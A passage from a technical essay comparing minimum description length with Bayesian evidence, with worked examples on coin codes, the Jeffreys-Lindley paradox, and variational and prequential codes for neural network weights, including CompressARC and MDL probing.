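Predicting forward also helps the evidence resist overfitting without a separate penalty, because each prediction is tested on data that played no part in forming it. Grünwald compares this with cross-validation, except that the code predicts each item exactly once and never from later items. Predicting with the best fit so far doesn't work. After two tails, the best-fitting coin has a heads probability of 0, so if the third toss is heads, the code needs infinitely many bits. The extra heads and tails in Laplace's and Jeffreys' rules prevent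 that.

Conversely, Grünwald and Roos show that any method that assigns probabilities to the next item, with or without a prior, defines a probability distribution over whole sequences and hence a code. Bayesian updating is one of many such methods.

### Is a code a prior under another name?

For coins, the Bayesian and MDL lengths usually differ by a fraction of a bit, but their justifications differ more. Rissanen held that a statistician should not assume that any distribution generated the data. He wrote, in a passage Grünwald quotes, that deductions from that assumption may be "entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand". In his view, a model class is a language for describing regularities, and noise is whatever the class fails to compress. Data that look noisy now may therefore compress well under a class devised later.

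Grünwald turns this into an objection to priors. Spam filters often use a model that treats the words in a message as independent. The assumption is false, but the model is useful. A strict Bayesian who puts a prior on its parameters gives probability 1 to a family of distributions that they know doesn't contain the true distribution. In MDL the same prior is only a device for getting short codes. Grünwald grants that some versions of Bayesianism, such as Bruno de Finetti's, avoid the problem.

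This is a fair point about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't guarantee that MDL gives better results. Grünwald himself reports that both MDL and Bayesian methods can choose badly when every candidate model is far from the process that produced the data. He and John Langford constructed classification problems in which one version of MDL keeps overfitting no matter how much data it gets.

Wallace's minimum message length is closer to Bayesian inference than MDL is. Wallace chose the code with the smallest expected total length under a subjective prior, whereas MDL looks at worst-case regret. But his messages always have two parts, so they contain a definite estimate of the parameters, while a strict Bayesian would report the whole posterior, meaning the prior updated on the data. Grünwald illustrates why someone might prefer a single estimate with the example of a biologist reconstructing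 an evolutionary tree, who can do little with a blend of many different trees.

Estimating a parameter by the peak of its posterior density gives a result that depends on the scale. Suppose one toss lands heads and the prior on the coin's bias is uniform. The posterior density of the bias peaks at 1, but if the same posterior is written as a density over the log-odds, the peak is at a bias of 2/3. Wallace's message avoids this because it specifies the bias only to limited precision. It therefore represents an interval, which has the same probability on either scale. In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2007) present the method as a form of Bayesianism and use it to answer objections to Bayesian inference.

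MacKay saw no real difference between MDL and Bayesian model comparison. He argued in 1992 that the evidence already gives the length of the ideal message and that any practical version of MDL only approximates that length, so he could "see no advantage in MDL". In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, he wrote that the two "are identical". If so, choosing a code means choosing a prior.

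The shortest description and the highest Bayesian evidence are the same for a two-part code, since using 5 bits to encode each of 32 biases amounts to giving each a prior probability of 1/32. They differ slightly for NML. With a fixed prior, the probability that the first two tosses are both heads can't depend on how many tosses come later. The NML code for two tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.4. The NML code for three tosses gives 0.346 to three heads and 0.051 to two heads followed by a tail, a total of 0.397, so no single prior produces both codes. The difference shrinks as n grows, and in some cases, such as regression with normal noise of known width and a suitable luckiness function, NML and the evidence are exactly equal.

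So the Bayesian reply holds in a weaker form. Every code is a probability distribution over data sets, but not every code averages over a prior. As Grünwald describes it, a Bayesian has to use an average but may choose any prior, while an MDL statistician may use other kinds of code but has to aim for small worst-case regret. When the parametric complexity is finite, that aim determines which code to use, and a Bayesian who wanted the same answer would have to use a prior very close to Jeffreys'.

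### Widening the prior

MacKay saw no need to find the right prior, because each prior defines a separate model and we can compare models by their evidence. So it is important to know how much the evidence depends on the prior's width.

Take 1,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1. One class says that the true mean is zero. The other leaves it free, with a uniform prior between −K and K. The average is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so the best-fitting mean saves 7.2 bits on the data. Against that saving stands the Occam factor:

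| Limit K | Cost of the free mean, in bits | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | free mean, 6 to 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | zero, 1.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 14.6 | zero, 170 to 1 |

Every row has the same measurements, and after all 1,000 of them the class with a free mean makes practically the same predictions. By then the posterior is a narrow peak around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and limits of 1 or 1,000 are too far away to affect it. The chain rule shows that the extra bits come from the first measurement, which has a probability density of 1/20 with K = 10 and 1/2,000 with K = 1,000. That accounts for the whole 6.6-bit difference between the two rows, and every later prediction is practically identical. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, not how well the updated model will predict.

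Widening the prior without limit makes the cost infinite. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, recall Dennis Lindley's 1957 observation that if the prior on the free parameter has infinite variance, a Bayesian selects the class with the parameter fixed at zero, whatever the data. The paradox also arises when the prior is fixed and the sample grows. If K is still 1 and the average is still 3.2 standard errors from zero, but there are a million measurements, the saving is still 7.2 bits while the cost rises to 9.6, so the class with the parameter fixed at zero is selected. A conventional significance test gives the same result for both samples, since its p-value depends only on the number of standard errors. As *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) points out, a large enough sample can make the evidence favour zero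 by any factor.

The effect of sample size is easier to defend than the effect of the prior's width. With a million measurements the average is only 0.003 from zero, and nearly all the means that the prior allowed would have put it much further away. But the width is arbitrary if nobody had a reason to choose 10 over 1,000. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) stresses that this is a problem even without a reversal, because when the evidence favours a new effect, an arbitrary width may largely determine by how much.

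MacKay allows trying several priors and keeping the best, but this lets the data influence the choice of prior. A limit of 0.2 favours the free mean by 29 to 1, but nobody would have proposed that limit before seeing the average. An honest sender would have to use extra bits to name the limit, and a Bayesian would need a prior over the limits.

MDL avoids only part of this problem. For a coin, NML has no width to choose, because a bias can't lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The sample-size effect remains. 62 heads in 100 tosses and 5,120 in 10,000 are both 2.4 standard deviations from an even split, but NML selects the biased coin in the first case and the fair one in the second. NML doesn't help with the free mean, because Jeffreys' prior is uniform here and the NML complexity with a limit of K is therefore the cost in the table.

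Letting the first measurement set the scale also works for both description length and Bayesian evidence. A Bayesian starts from a flat prior with no limits, updates it on the first measurement to get a proper distribution, and scores the classes on the remaining 999. K then drops out, but the result depends on which measurement came first. If it was 0, the free mean wins by 2.2 bits. If it was 2, the zero mean wins by 0.7 bits, because the calculation has discarded a measurement that the class with a zero mean would have encoded badly. About 8% of the measurements lie far enough from zero to reverse the choice. Averaged over every possible first measurement, the free mean leads by 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 to 1, compared with 29 to 1 under the prior chosen in hindsight.

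## How can the weights of a neural network be turned into bits?

The evidence for a neural network is an average over every possible setting of its weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of realistic size. An explicit code for the weights gives a code length that people can compute. This length depends on what the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, because whatever they already share takes no bits to send.

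*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the usual set-up for sending image labels. The sender and receiver share the images, a code for the weights, and an architecture, meaning the number of layers and the connections between units. The receiver can't train the network without the labels, so the sender has to transmit the weights first.

A million weights stored at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times the 166,000 bits needed to list the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. At 32 bits per weight, even a network that predicted every label perfectly would need fewer than about 5,200 weights to take up less space than the list.

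Part of this is due to a wasteful number format. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in such models, and some are far more common than others, so the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. They encoded it with a Huffman code, a prefix code that gives common values shorter codewords, and shrank a model with 405 billion weights from 812 to 551 gigabytes without changing any weight. *ZipServ* (2026) reports similar figures for other models, about 10.6 bits per weight. At that rate a million weights still take more than 60 times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels. The signs and digits hardly compress, so a much shorter code has to change the weights.

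### Fewer and coarser weights

In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) first prune the network by deleting the connections with the smallest weights and retraining the rest. They then sort each layer's remaining weights into clusters, give every weight in a cluster the same value, and retrain those shared values. The sender transmits a codebook of the shared values and, for each remaining weight, a short index into it. A Huffman code shortens the indices further.

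Suppose pruning leaves 80 of a layer's 1,000 weights nonzero, and each of these takes one of four shared values. The values occur 40, 20, 10 and 10 times, so a Huffman code gives them codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

| What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|
| How many weights survive | 10 |
| Which ones survive | 398 |
| The codebook: four values at 32 bits each | 128 |
| The lengths of the four codewords | 8 |
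| The codeword for each surviving weight | 140 |
| Total | 684 |

The original layer took 32,000 bits, so the code is about 47 times shorter. More than half of the code describes the positions of the surviving weights. This part takes 398 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 80 weights out of 1,000. That is about 5 bits per surviving weight, compared with 1.75 bits for its value. Han and colleagues encode positions by sending the gap from each surviving weight to the next. With 5 bits per gap, this would take 400 bits here, plus the bits for a few zeros inserted where a gap is too long to fit.

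The codebook matters mostly in small layers. In Han and colleagues' example, 16 weights share four values, and the codebook takes 128 of the 160 bits.

Their method reduced AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, from 240 to 6.9 megabytes without loss of accuracy. The weights that remained took about 4 bits each for their values and 3.2 for their positions. But 6.9 megabytes is 55 million bits, more than four times the roughly 12 million needed for the labels of the 1.2 million training images. Han and colleagues had no reason to make this comparison, because they wanted networks to fit on phones, where a network's size matters regardless of how many images it was trained on.

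Like any code, this one implies a prior, which gives high probability to networks with many zero weights and few distinct values. An ordinarily trained network is very improbable under that prior, and the retraining steps find a probable network that works about as well.

### A few coordinates in a random subspace

Instead of shortening each weight, the sender can train fewer numbers in the first place. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, start with D random weights, θ₀, and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. They keep both fixed and train only a list φ of d numbers:

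θ = θ₀ + Pφ

The sender transmits φ and two seeds, the short numbers that start a random number generator. The receiver runs the same generator with these seeds to rebuild θ₀ and P, then uses them with φ to compute all the weights.

Li and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why so few numbers can be enough. A model has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and it solves the problem if the weights in each group add up to a given total. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly meets that space somewhere, and ten numbers specify where.

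On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 coordinates to reach 90% of its ordinary accuracy. A convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across the image, needed about 290 coordinates for its 44,426 weights. At 32 bits each, 290 coordinates take 9,280 bits, far less than the 200,000 bits for the labels. Among 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of coordinates varied by a factor of only 1.33.

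The 9,280 bits don't include the labels, which take more bits when the network is less accurate. If predictions are right 90% of the time and the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong, correcting them takes about 0.79 bits per label, or 47,000 bits in total. A real network is more confident on some images than on others, which would lower the total. The coordinates also don't need 32 bits each, since the half-logarithm rule gives about 8 bits per coordinate for 60,000 examples, or 2,300 bits for all 290.

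A seed takes few bits to specify only if the sender uses whatever it produces. A sender who tries a million seeds and keeps the best needs 20 bits to identify it.

### Weights with a margin of error

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp begin with a code that rounds every weight to the same fine spacing and uses a normal distribution as the prior. The length of a weight's codeword is then a constant plus a multiple of the weight's square, so minimising the total description length is the same as training with weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

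They objected that this code states every weight equally precisely, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". Some weights can change a lot without affecting the predictions, so rough values are enough for them. Rounding these weights more coarsely is awkward during training, because the code length of a rounded weight changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

They therefore replaced each weight with a normal distribution that has its own mean and width. Training adjusts both. A wide distribution means that the weight's exact value matters little. The "bits-back" argument shows that the sender never has to transmit the mean or the width, so using two numbers per weight instead of one does not double the message.

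Besides the images and the architecture, the sender and receiver must now share a prior P for the weights, a fine spacing t for rounding them, and the exact learning algorithm, including any random choices it makes. Q denotes the trained distribution over the weights.

1. The sender trains the network and obtains Q.
2. The sender picks precise weights w from Q, using a string of random bits to make the choice. The string can be a second message, such as a compressed file, that the receiver wants anyway.
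3. The sender encodes w with the prior, which takes −log₂(t P(w)) bits.
4. The sender encodes the labels with the network whose weights are w.
5. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels. The receiver now has everything the sender trained on, so running the same algorithm produces the same Q.
6. Knowing Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice. There are −log₂(t Q(w)) of them.

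The bits recovered in step 6 have reached the receiver at no extra cost, so it is fair to subtract them. Subtracting them from the bits in step 3 leaves log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), and the spacing t cancels out. The average of this quantity over Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, or KL(Q‖P). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The full cost is

KL(Q‖P) + average over Q of −log₂ p(labels given w)

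This is the variational code. According to *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004), Wallace, who had developed minimum message length, introduced the scheme in 1990, and Hinton and van Camp named it.

### One weight in numbers

When P and Q are both normal, the divergence in bits is

log₂(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q² + (μ_Q − μ_P)² − σ_P²) / (2σ_P² ln 2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. Take the smallest possible network, a single weight whose value is also the output. The data are 99 measurements with an average of 1.01 and normal noise of standard deviation 1. The prior on the weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that training gives Q a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

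If the sender rounds the weight to a spacing of 0.001, sending it takes 12.0 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.7, so the net length is 3.3 bits. With a spacing of 0.000001, sending it takes 22.0 bits and the receiver recovers 18.7, so the net length is still 3.3 bits. The half-logarithm rule also gives 3.3 bits for 99 measurements.

The width of Q does affect the total. A narrower distribution takes more bits to send, and a wider one leads to worse predictions:

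| Width of Q | Bits for the weight | Extra bits for the data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.65 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.18 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.71 | 4.04 |
| 0.2 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 5.21 |

This is the same trade-off as choosing a grid for the bias of a coin, except that gradient descent can find the best width for each weight separately. If the data give no information about a weight, the best Q for it is the prior, and the weight takes no bits, whereas a fixed-width code would still use 32 bits for it.

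### Storing the network without the data

The receiver can recover the random bits only by rerunning the training, which requires the labels. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, point out that this makes it unclear how to get the bits back when the aim is to store a network and discard its training data.

They propose a code that reaches about the same length without a refund. The sender and receiver use a shared random generator to draw the same list of candidate weights from the prior. The sender picks a candidate at random, favouring those that are much more probable under Q than under the prior, and transmits its position in the list. A list of 2^KL candidates is about long enough for the chosen one to look like a draw from Q, and naming a position in it takes KL bits. For the single weight above, the list has about ten numbers. A network whose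 divergence is 10,000 bits would need 2^10,000 candidates, so the method can encode only a few bits' worth of weights at a time.

### How much longer than the evidence?

The average in the variational cost is an average over Q of

log₂ [ Q(w) / (P(w) p(labels given w)) ]

By Bayes' rule, the denominator equals the posterior probability of w multiplied by the evidence. The evidence doesn't depend on w, so it comes out of the average:

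cost = −log₂ evidence + KL(Q‖posterior)

The length of the variational code equals the length of the code based on the evidence plus the divergence of Q from the true posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the variational code is never the shorter of the two. Honkela and Valpola derive the divergence in this form, whereas Blier and Ollivier print it with the two distributions in the wrong order.

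In the single-weight example, the true posterior is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The row for a width of 0.1 therefore matches the evidence, and the other rows exceed it by 2.61, 0.46 and 1.16 bits.

For a real network the gap doesn't close, because Hinton and van Camp's Q treats the weights as independent, as most later versions do. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights, each with the same prior as before, and there are again 99 measurements. The data determine the sum to within about 0.1, but each weight could be off by 0.7 as long as the other makes up for it. An independent Q can't represent this, so it has to hold both weights to within 0.1, which makes the code 2.8 bits longer than the one based on the evidence. Hinton and van Camp knew that their cost overstates the information in weights whose errors are linked, so they hoped training would steer the network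 towards weights whose errors are independent. They didn't know how much would be lost by treating the weights as independent.

### The shortest description was a useless network

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a problem with very little data. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules to predict how effective a molecule is from 128 measurements of it. Without any penalty on the weights, the network's squared error on 420 test molecules was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. With the variational cost it was 29%, slightly better than the 32% from well-tuned weight decay.

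However, a different network had the shortest description. All but one of its weights were equal, and its error was about the same as guessing the average. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. They avoided the useless network by multiplying the weight cost by 0.05 at first and raising the multiplier to 1 in stages, so that a network learned something before the full cost applied.

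With so few molecules, the network could not save many bits. If the better network fitted the training molecules about as well as the test molecules, it saved about 95 bits compared with guessing the average. Its 521 weights would then have had to average less than 0.2 bits each for the total description to be shorter. The network may have fitted the training molecules more closely and saved more, but evidently not enough to offset the bits needed for its weights.

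The prior probably contributed too. It was a mixture of five normal distributions that training adjusted to suit the weights, and Hinton and van Camp did not count the bits needed to describe it. Such a prior can narrow around a single value, and weights with that value then take almost no bits.

They could also compute the exact cost only for networks with one hidden layer and a linear output. Alex Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a random sampling method that works for most networks.

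### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used a code of this kind to solve visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then produce the second grid for a new first grid. Their method, CompressARC, looks for a short description of all the grids in a puzzle, and the missing grid can be whatever that description produces. They reason that the shortest description will probably use the rule.

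For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a new network with 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone, starting from random values. The network turns an array of random numbers, z, into probabilities for the colour of every cell. Training adjusts the weights and a normal distribution for each entry of z. The loss is the divergence of these distributions from a standard normal plus the bits needed to encode the known grids. This is the variational cost with z in place of the weights. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, and the answer is roughly the grid the network produces most often during training.

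In 2025, CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card for each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists its scores as 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It won third prize among the papers in the 2025 competition. CompressARC learns from one puzzle at a time, and systems trained on far more data had already done much better. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) quotes François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, as saying that it is saturated.

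Because the cost is a sum over the parts of z, Liao and Gu could see where the description of a puzzle was stored. In one puzzle, the rule colours boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. Fourteen of the 18 parts of z ended up with no information. The other four included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions. In some runs, the information in one of these four also dropped to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer. Liao and Gu never saw a part regain information once it had lost it all. Similarly, Hinton and van Camp's optimisation rarely recovered once the weights held almost no information.

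CompressARC is weaker evidence for MDL than its description suggests. In a blog post about the method, Liao and Gu derive a code with three parts, for the weights, z and the corrections to the output, but the program they ran leaves out the weights. At 32 bits each, the 76,000 weights would take 2.4 million bits, while listing seven grids of the largest size, 30 by 30 cells, takes about 21,000. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think that counting the weights might improve the results. Their loss also counts the corrections more heavily than z, so it isn't a plain code length even for those two parts.

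It is also unclear how much of CompressARC's success is due to its loss. Liao and Gu designed the architecture by hand for these puzzles, so that swapping colours or rotating the grids changes the output in the same way. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75% of the evaluation set, but it differed from CompressARC in both architecture and loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

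Liao and Gu proposed sharing one network across all 400 evaluation puzzles. Even 32-bit weights would then take only about 6,100 bits per puzzle, though each puzzle would also need a small adjustment of its own. They did not test this because training on all the puzzles at once would have slowed down their experiments.

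## Can the data be compressed without sending the weights?

A sender can leave the weights out of the message if the receiver trains the same network on the data already received. The chain rule allows the same approach for a coin, because a code that predicts each toss from the earlier ones doesn't need to include the bias. Blier and Ollivier used this idea to compress image labels with neural networks. The code is called prequential, short for "predictive sequential", after an approach the statistician Philip Dawid developed in 1984.

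Retraining after every label would take too long, so the sender retrains only after each block of labels. The procedure for the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 is as follows.

1. The sender encodes the first 10 labels with a uniform code, which takes 3.32 bits per label, or 33 bits.
2. The receiver decodes them. Both sides now have the same ten labelled images, and each trains a network on them. They start from the same weights and follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical networks.
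3. The sender encodes the next 10 labels with that network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes them with its own copy.
4. Both sides train on the 20 labels sent so far and use the result for the next 20, then train on 40, and so on, doubling each time.
5. A network trained on 40,960 labels encodes the last 9,040.

The code length is the 33 bits for the first block plus the network's total loss on the later blocks, with the loss on each block measured before the network trains on it. The receiver can then train on all 50,000 labels to obtain the final network.

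If training time is proportional to the number of examples, these 13 training runs take about 1.6 times as long as one run on the full set. Retraining after every label would take about 25,000 times as long. Encoding in blocks makes the message somewhat longer, because one network encodes up to 20,480 labels without being trained on any of them.

### What the receiver already has

The sender and receiver both need the images, the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. The seed and the settings take few bits, but the training program takes more. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) therefore adds the length of the learning algorithm to the prequential code length. A 10-kilobyte program takes 80,000 bits, about half the number needed to list all the CIFAR-10 labels.

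The program's length stays the same however many labels there are, and it nearly cancels when comparing two networks that use almost the same program. It matters more for the claim that a network compresses a small data set at all. The shared program can also contain knowledge about the data. A convolutional architecture suits images, and training on altered copies of each picture relies on the assumption that the alterations don't change the label. This knowledge shortens the message even though it wasn't learned from the 50,000 labels.

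### Blier and Ollivier's comparison

The table gives the lengths that Blier and Ollivier reported for sending the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Pruned and coarsened weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Coordinates in a random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
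| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The rows marked "over" are lower bounds because they count only the weights. They use other researchers' networks, and the publications did not always give the loss needed to count the labels too. For the random subspace on CIFAR-10, whose network was about 70% accurate, the labels would add roughly 92,000 bits and make the total longer than the uniform code, unless each coordinate took about 8 bits instead of 32.

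Blier and Ollivier give two sets of figures for the variational code. Their main table lists 22,200 bits and 98.2% test accuracy on MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their text and a later table give 24,100 bits and 95.5% on MNIST, and 61.6% on CIFAR-10. They also write that the prequential code is six times shorter on MNIST, which fits 24,100 bits better. The ranking is the same with either set. The prequential networks reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10.

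The 428 million bits correspond to a network with about 13 million weights. For a network of that size, 45,300 bits is about one bit for every 300 weights, and those bits also cover the labels. So a network can have many weights and still compress its data.

Blier and Ollivier chose the best network for each code separately, so their comparison of codes is also a comparison of networks. Small networks with two convolutional layers gave the shortest variational codes, whereas the best prequential code for CIFAR-10 came from a network with 13 convolutional layers. The same 13-layer network had a longer code when they trained it without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and without altered copies of the images. The prequential code length therefore measures a network together with its training procedure.

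### Labels that nobody can compress

Large image classifiers can learn to reproduce random labels for their training images. Blier and Ollivier tested whether such memorisation could produce a short code. They gave MNIST images random labels and trained a network with three hidden layers to minimise the variational code length. With the true labels, the total code length fell well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights held no information.

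By the counting argument for random strings, no other code is likely to have done noticeably better.

The prequential code penalises memorisation directly. Suppose a network has memorised the random labels sent so far and assigns 99% probability to one label for each new image. It will be wrong nine times in ten, and each label it gets wrong takes about 9.8 bits to send. The average is 8.8 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for the uniform code.

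### Paying for a slow start

A large network can also be overconfident on real labels when trained on only a few of them. On CIFAR-10, the best network in Blier and Ollivier's experiments encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels. But it had used so many extra bits on the earlier labels that its total fell below the uniform code's only after 5,000.

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, named this the catch-up phenomenon. Suppose a small model needs 2 bits per label, while a large one needs 5 bits per label for the first 1,000 and 1 bit per label after that. The large model is better from label 1,001 onwards, but its total code length doesn't match the small model's until label 4,000. Averaging the two models by Bayes' rule hardly helps, because each model's weight depends on its total code length so far.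 At label 1,500 the large model is still 2,500 bits behind, so its weight is practically zero even though it now predicts better.

The remedy is to encode the early labels with the small model and then switch. In the example, this shortens the code for the first 4,000 labels from 8,000 bits to 5,000, plus the bits needed to specify when to switch. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) describes a prior in which a switch at step t has probability 1/(t(t+1)), so specifying a switch at step 1,000 takes about 20 bits. In one of their examples, Van Erven and colleagues found that switching gave a code about 40,000 bits shorter than ordinary Bayesian averaging did.

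Blier and Ollivier let the sender choose among four predictors for each block: the uniform code, a small convolutional network and the large network trained in two ways. Naming one of four predictors for each of 13 blocks takes 26 bits. This method shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45,300 bits to 34,600. They write that it saved more than 11,000 bits, but their figures give 10,700. On MNIST the method saved only about 50 bits. Choosing among copies of a single network trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, at 34,900 bits.

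### Why was the variational code so long?

Ordinary training gave a much shorter description length than variational training, which is odd because variational training minimises a description length. Classical theory does not explain the difference, because for well-behaved models the standard codes all have the same overhead up to a constant. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result.

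They suggest three possible causes. The optimiser may have failed to find the best distribution over the weights. The distributions they allowed, which treat the weights as independent, may all be far from the true posterior. Or the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one, perhaps because of the catch-up phenomenon. They think the prior is an unlikely cause, since normal priors of various widths gave similar results, and they leave the question open.

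The third possibility would be consistent with the earlier discussion of Bayesian evidence. The variational code can't be shorter than the evidence code for the same network and prior, but the prequential code can be, because ordinary training with early stopping predicts differently than Bayesian updating does.

Reviewers of Blier and Ollivier's paper complained that it had little theory and only two data sets. A prequential network can revisit the labels already sent in any order, though one reviewer worried that it couldn't shuffle its training data. The order in which the sender transmits the labels still affects the code length, unlike in the coin example, where the code length under a fixed prior depends only on the number of heads.

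### How much of the message describes the network?

A prequential message encodes only labels, but by the end the receiver can reproduce the weights. Blier and Ollivier proposed subtracting the bits that the final network needs to encode the same labels from the message's total length. They interpret the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of this. They use a code that gives shorter names to the weights that training would produce more often if the images stayed the same and the labels varied as they do in nature. If training involves no randomness, the average difference is at least the average length of the trained weights in that code. The theorem assumes that the final network fits the training labels well without memorising them so thoroughly that the weights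 almost determine the labels. Yang and colleagues could not check this assumption directly, and nobody can write the code down for a real network. The difference was negative in three of their 99 networks for CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 categories. These three networks had barely fitted their training data, so the assumption failed.

How much a network seems to have learned also depends on what one subtracts from the code length. Suppose a network encodes 1,000 random labels at 3.32 bits each and afterwards memorises them all. The final network needs almost no bits for these labels, so subtracting its loss on them correctly implies that the weights store about 3,320 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the final network's loss on test data. The memorising network does no better than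 chance on new random labels, so the difference is at most zero, which correctly reflects that it learned nothing it could use elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly counts only the bits above the loss at which learning levels off. By that measure, a simple model is one that a network learns from few examples.

### One pass instead of many

Retraining from scratch for every block wastes most of the earlier training. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, trained one network continuously. They add the network's loss on each small batch of new labels to the total, then train the network on that batch and a selection of earlier examples.

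Picking earlier examples at random from a very large data set is slow, so they used several pointers that each read the data from disk in order. At step t, each pointer jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes the replayed examples a roughly even sample of the data so far. After scoring each new batch, they also used it to adjust a single number that scales the network's confidence, which reduces the bits lost to overconfidence when data are scarce.

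Their shortest code lengths, converted from natural logarithms to bits, were about 3,000 for MNIST and 31,900 for CIFAR-10. They compare the CIFAR-10 length with Blier and Ollivier's 45,300 bits, which makes it 30% shorter, but it is only 8% shorter than the 34,600 bits with switching. For the labels of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, their shortest code took about 2.8 million bits, compared with 4.8 million for an earlier prequential estimate and more than 12 million for the uniform code.

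Continuous training gave the shortest codes at most levels of computing power, but retraining from scratch gave shorter ones on CIFAR-100 when computing power was plentiful. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that a network that starts on a small part of the data never generalises quite as well as one that starts with all of it. If so, continuous training overestimates the code length that the same architecture could achieve.

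A prequential code can also separate models that perform about equally well after training. In one experiment, researchers overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 such images, networks given one colour (red), two (red and green) or all three did about equally well on held-out images. But the description length was about 430 bits shorter for the network given only red. The extra bits for the other networks came mostly from the first 2,000 images, while those networks were learning to ignore the irrelevant colours.

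### Scoring what a language model represents

To find out whether a language model's activations contain some kind of information, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain the information, but a sufficiently powerful probe can also do well by learning the task itself.

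Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that a probe's accuracy often failed to distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights, or real grammatical labels from arbitrary ones. They instead scored probes by description length, using both a variational and a prequential code. The tasks included parts of speech, sentence structure and named entities, with activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The two codes generally agreed and were more informative and stable than accuracy.

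Two probes might each need 2 bits per label before they learn a task and 0.2 bits afterwards. If one learns it after 1,000 labels and the other after 50,000, their final accuracy can be identical, but their code lengths for 100,000 labels are 21,800 and 110,000 bits. The shorter code shows that the activations represent the property in a form that the probe can learn quickly. Neither total includes the language model's weights, because the sender and receiver both already have the activations. Leaving the weights out is reasonable when the question is about the activations, but it means that the score doesn't measure how simple the language model is.

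### Pretrained language models as compressors

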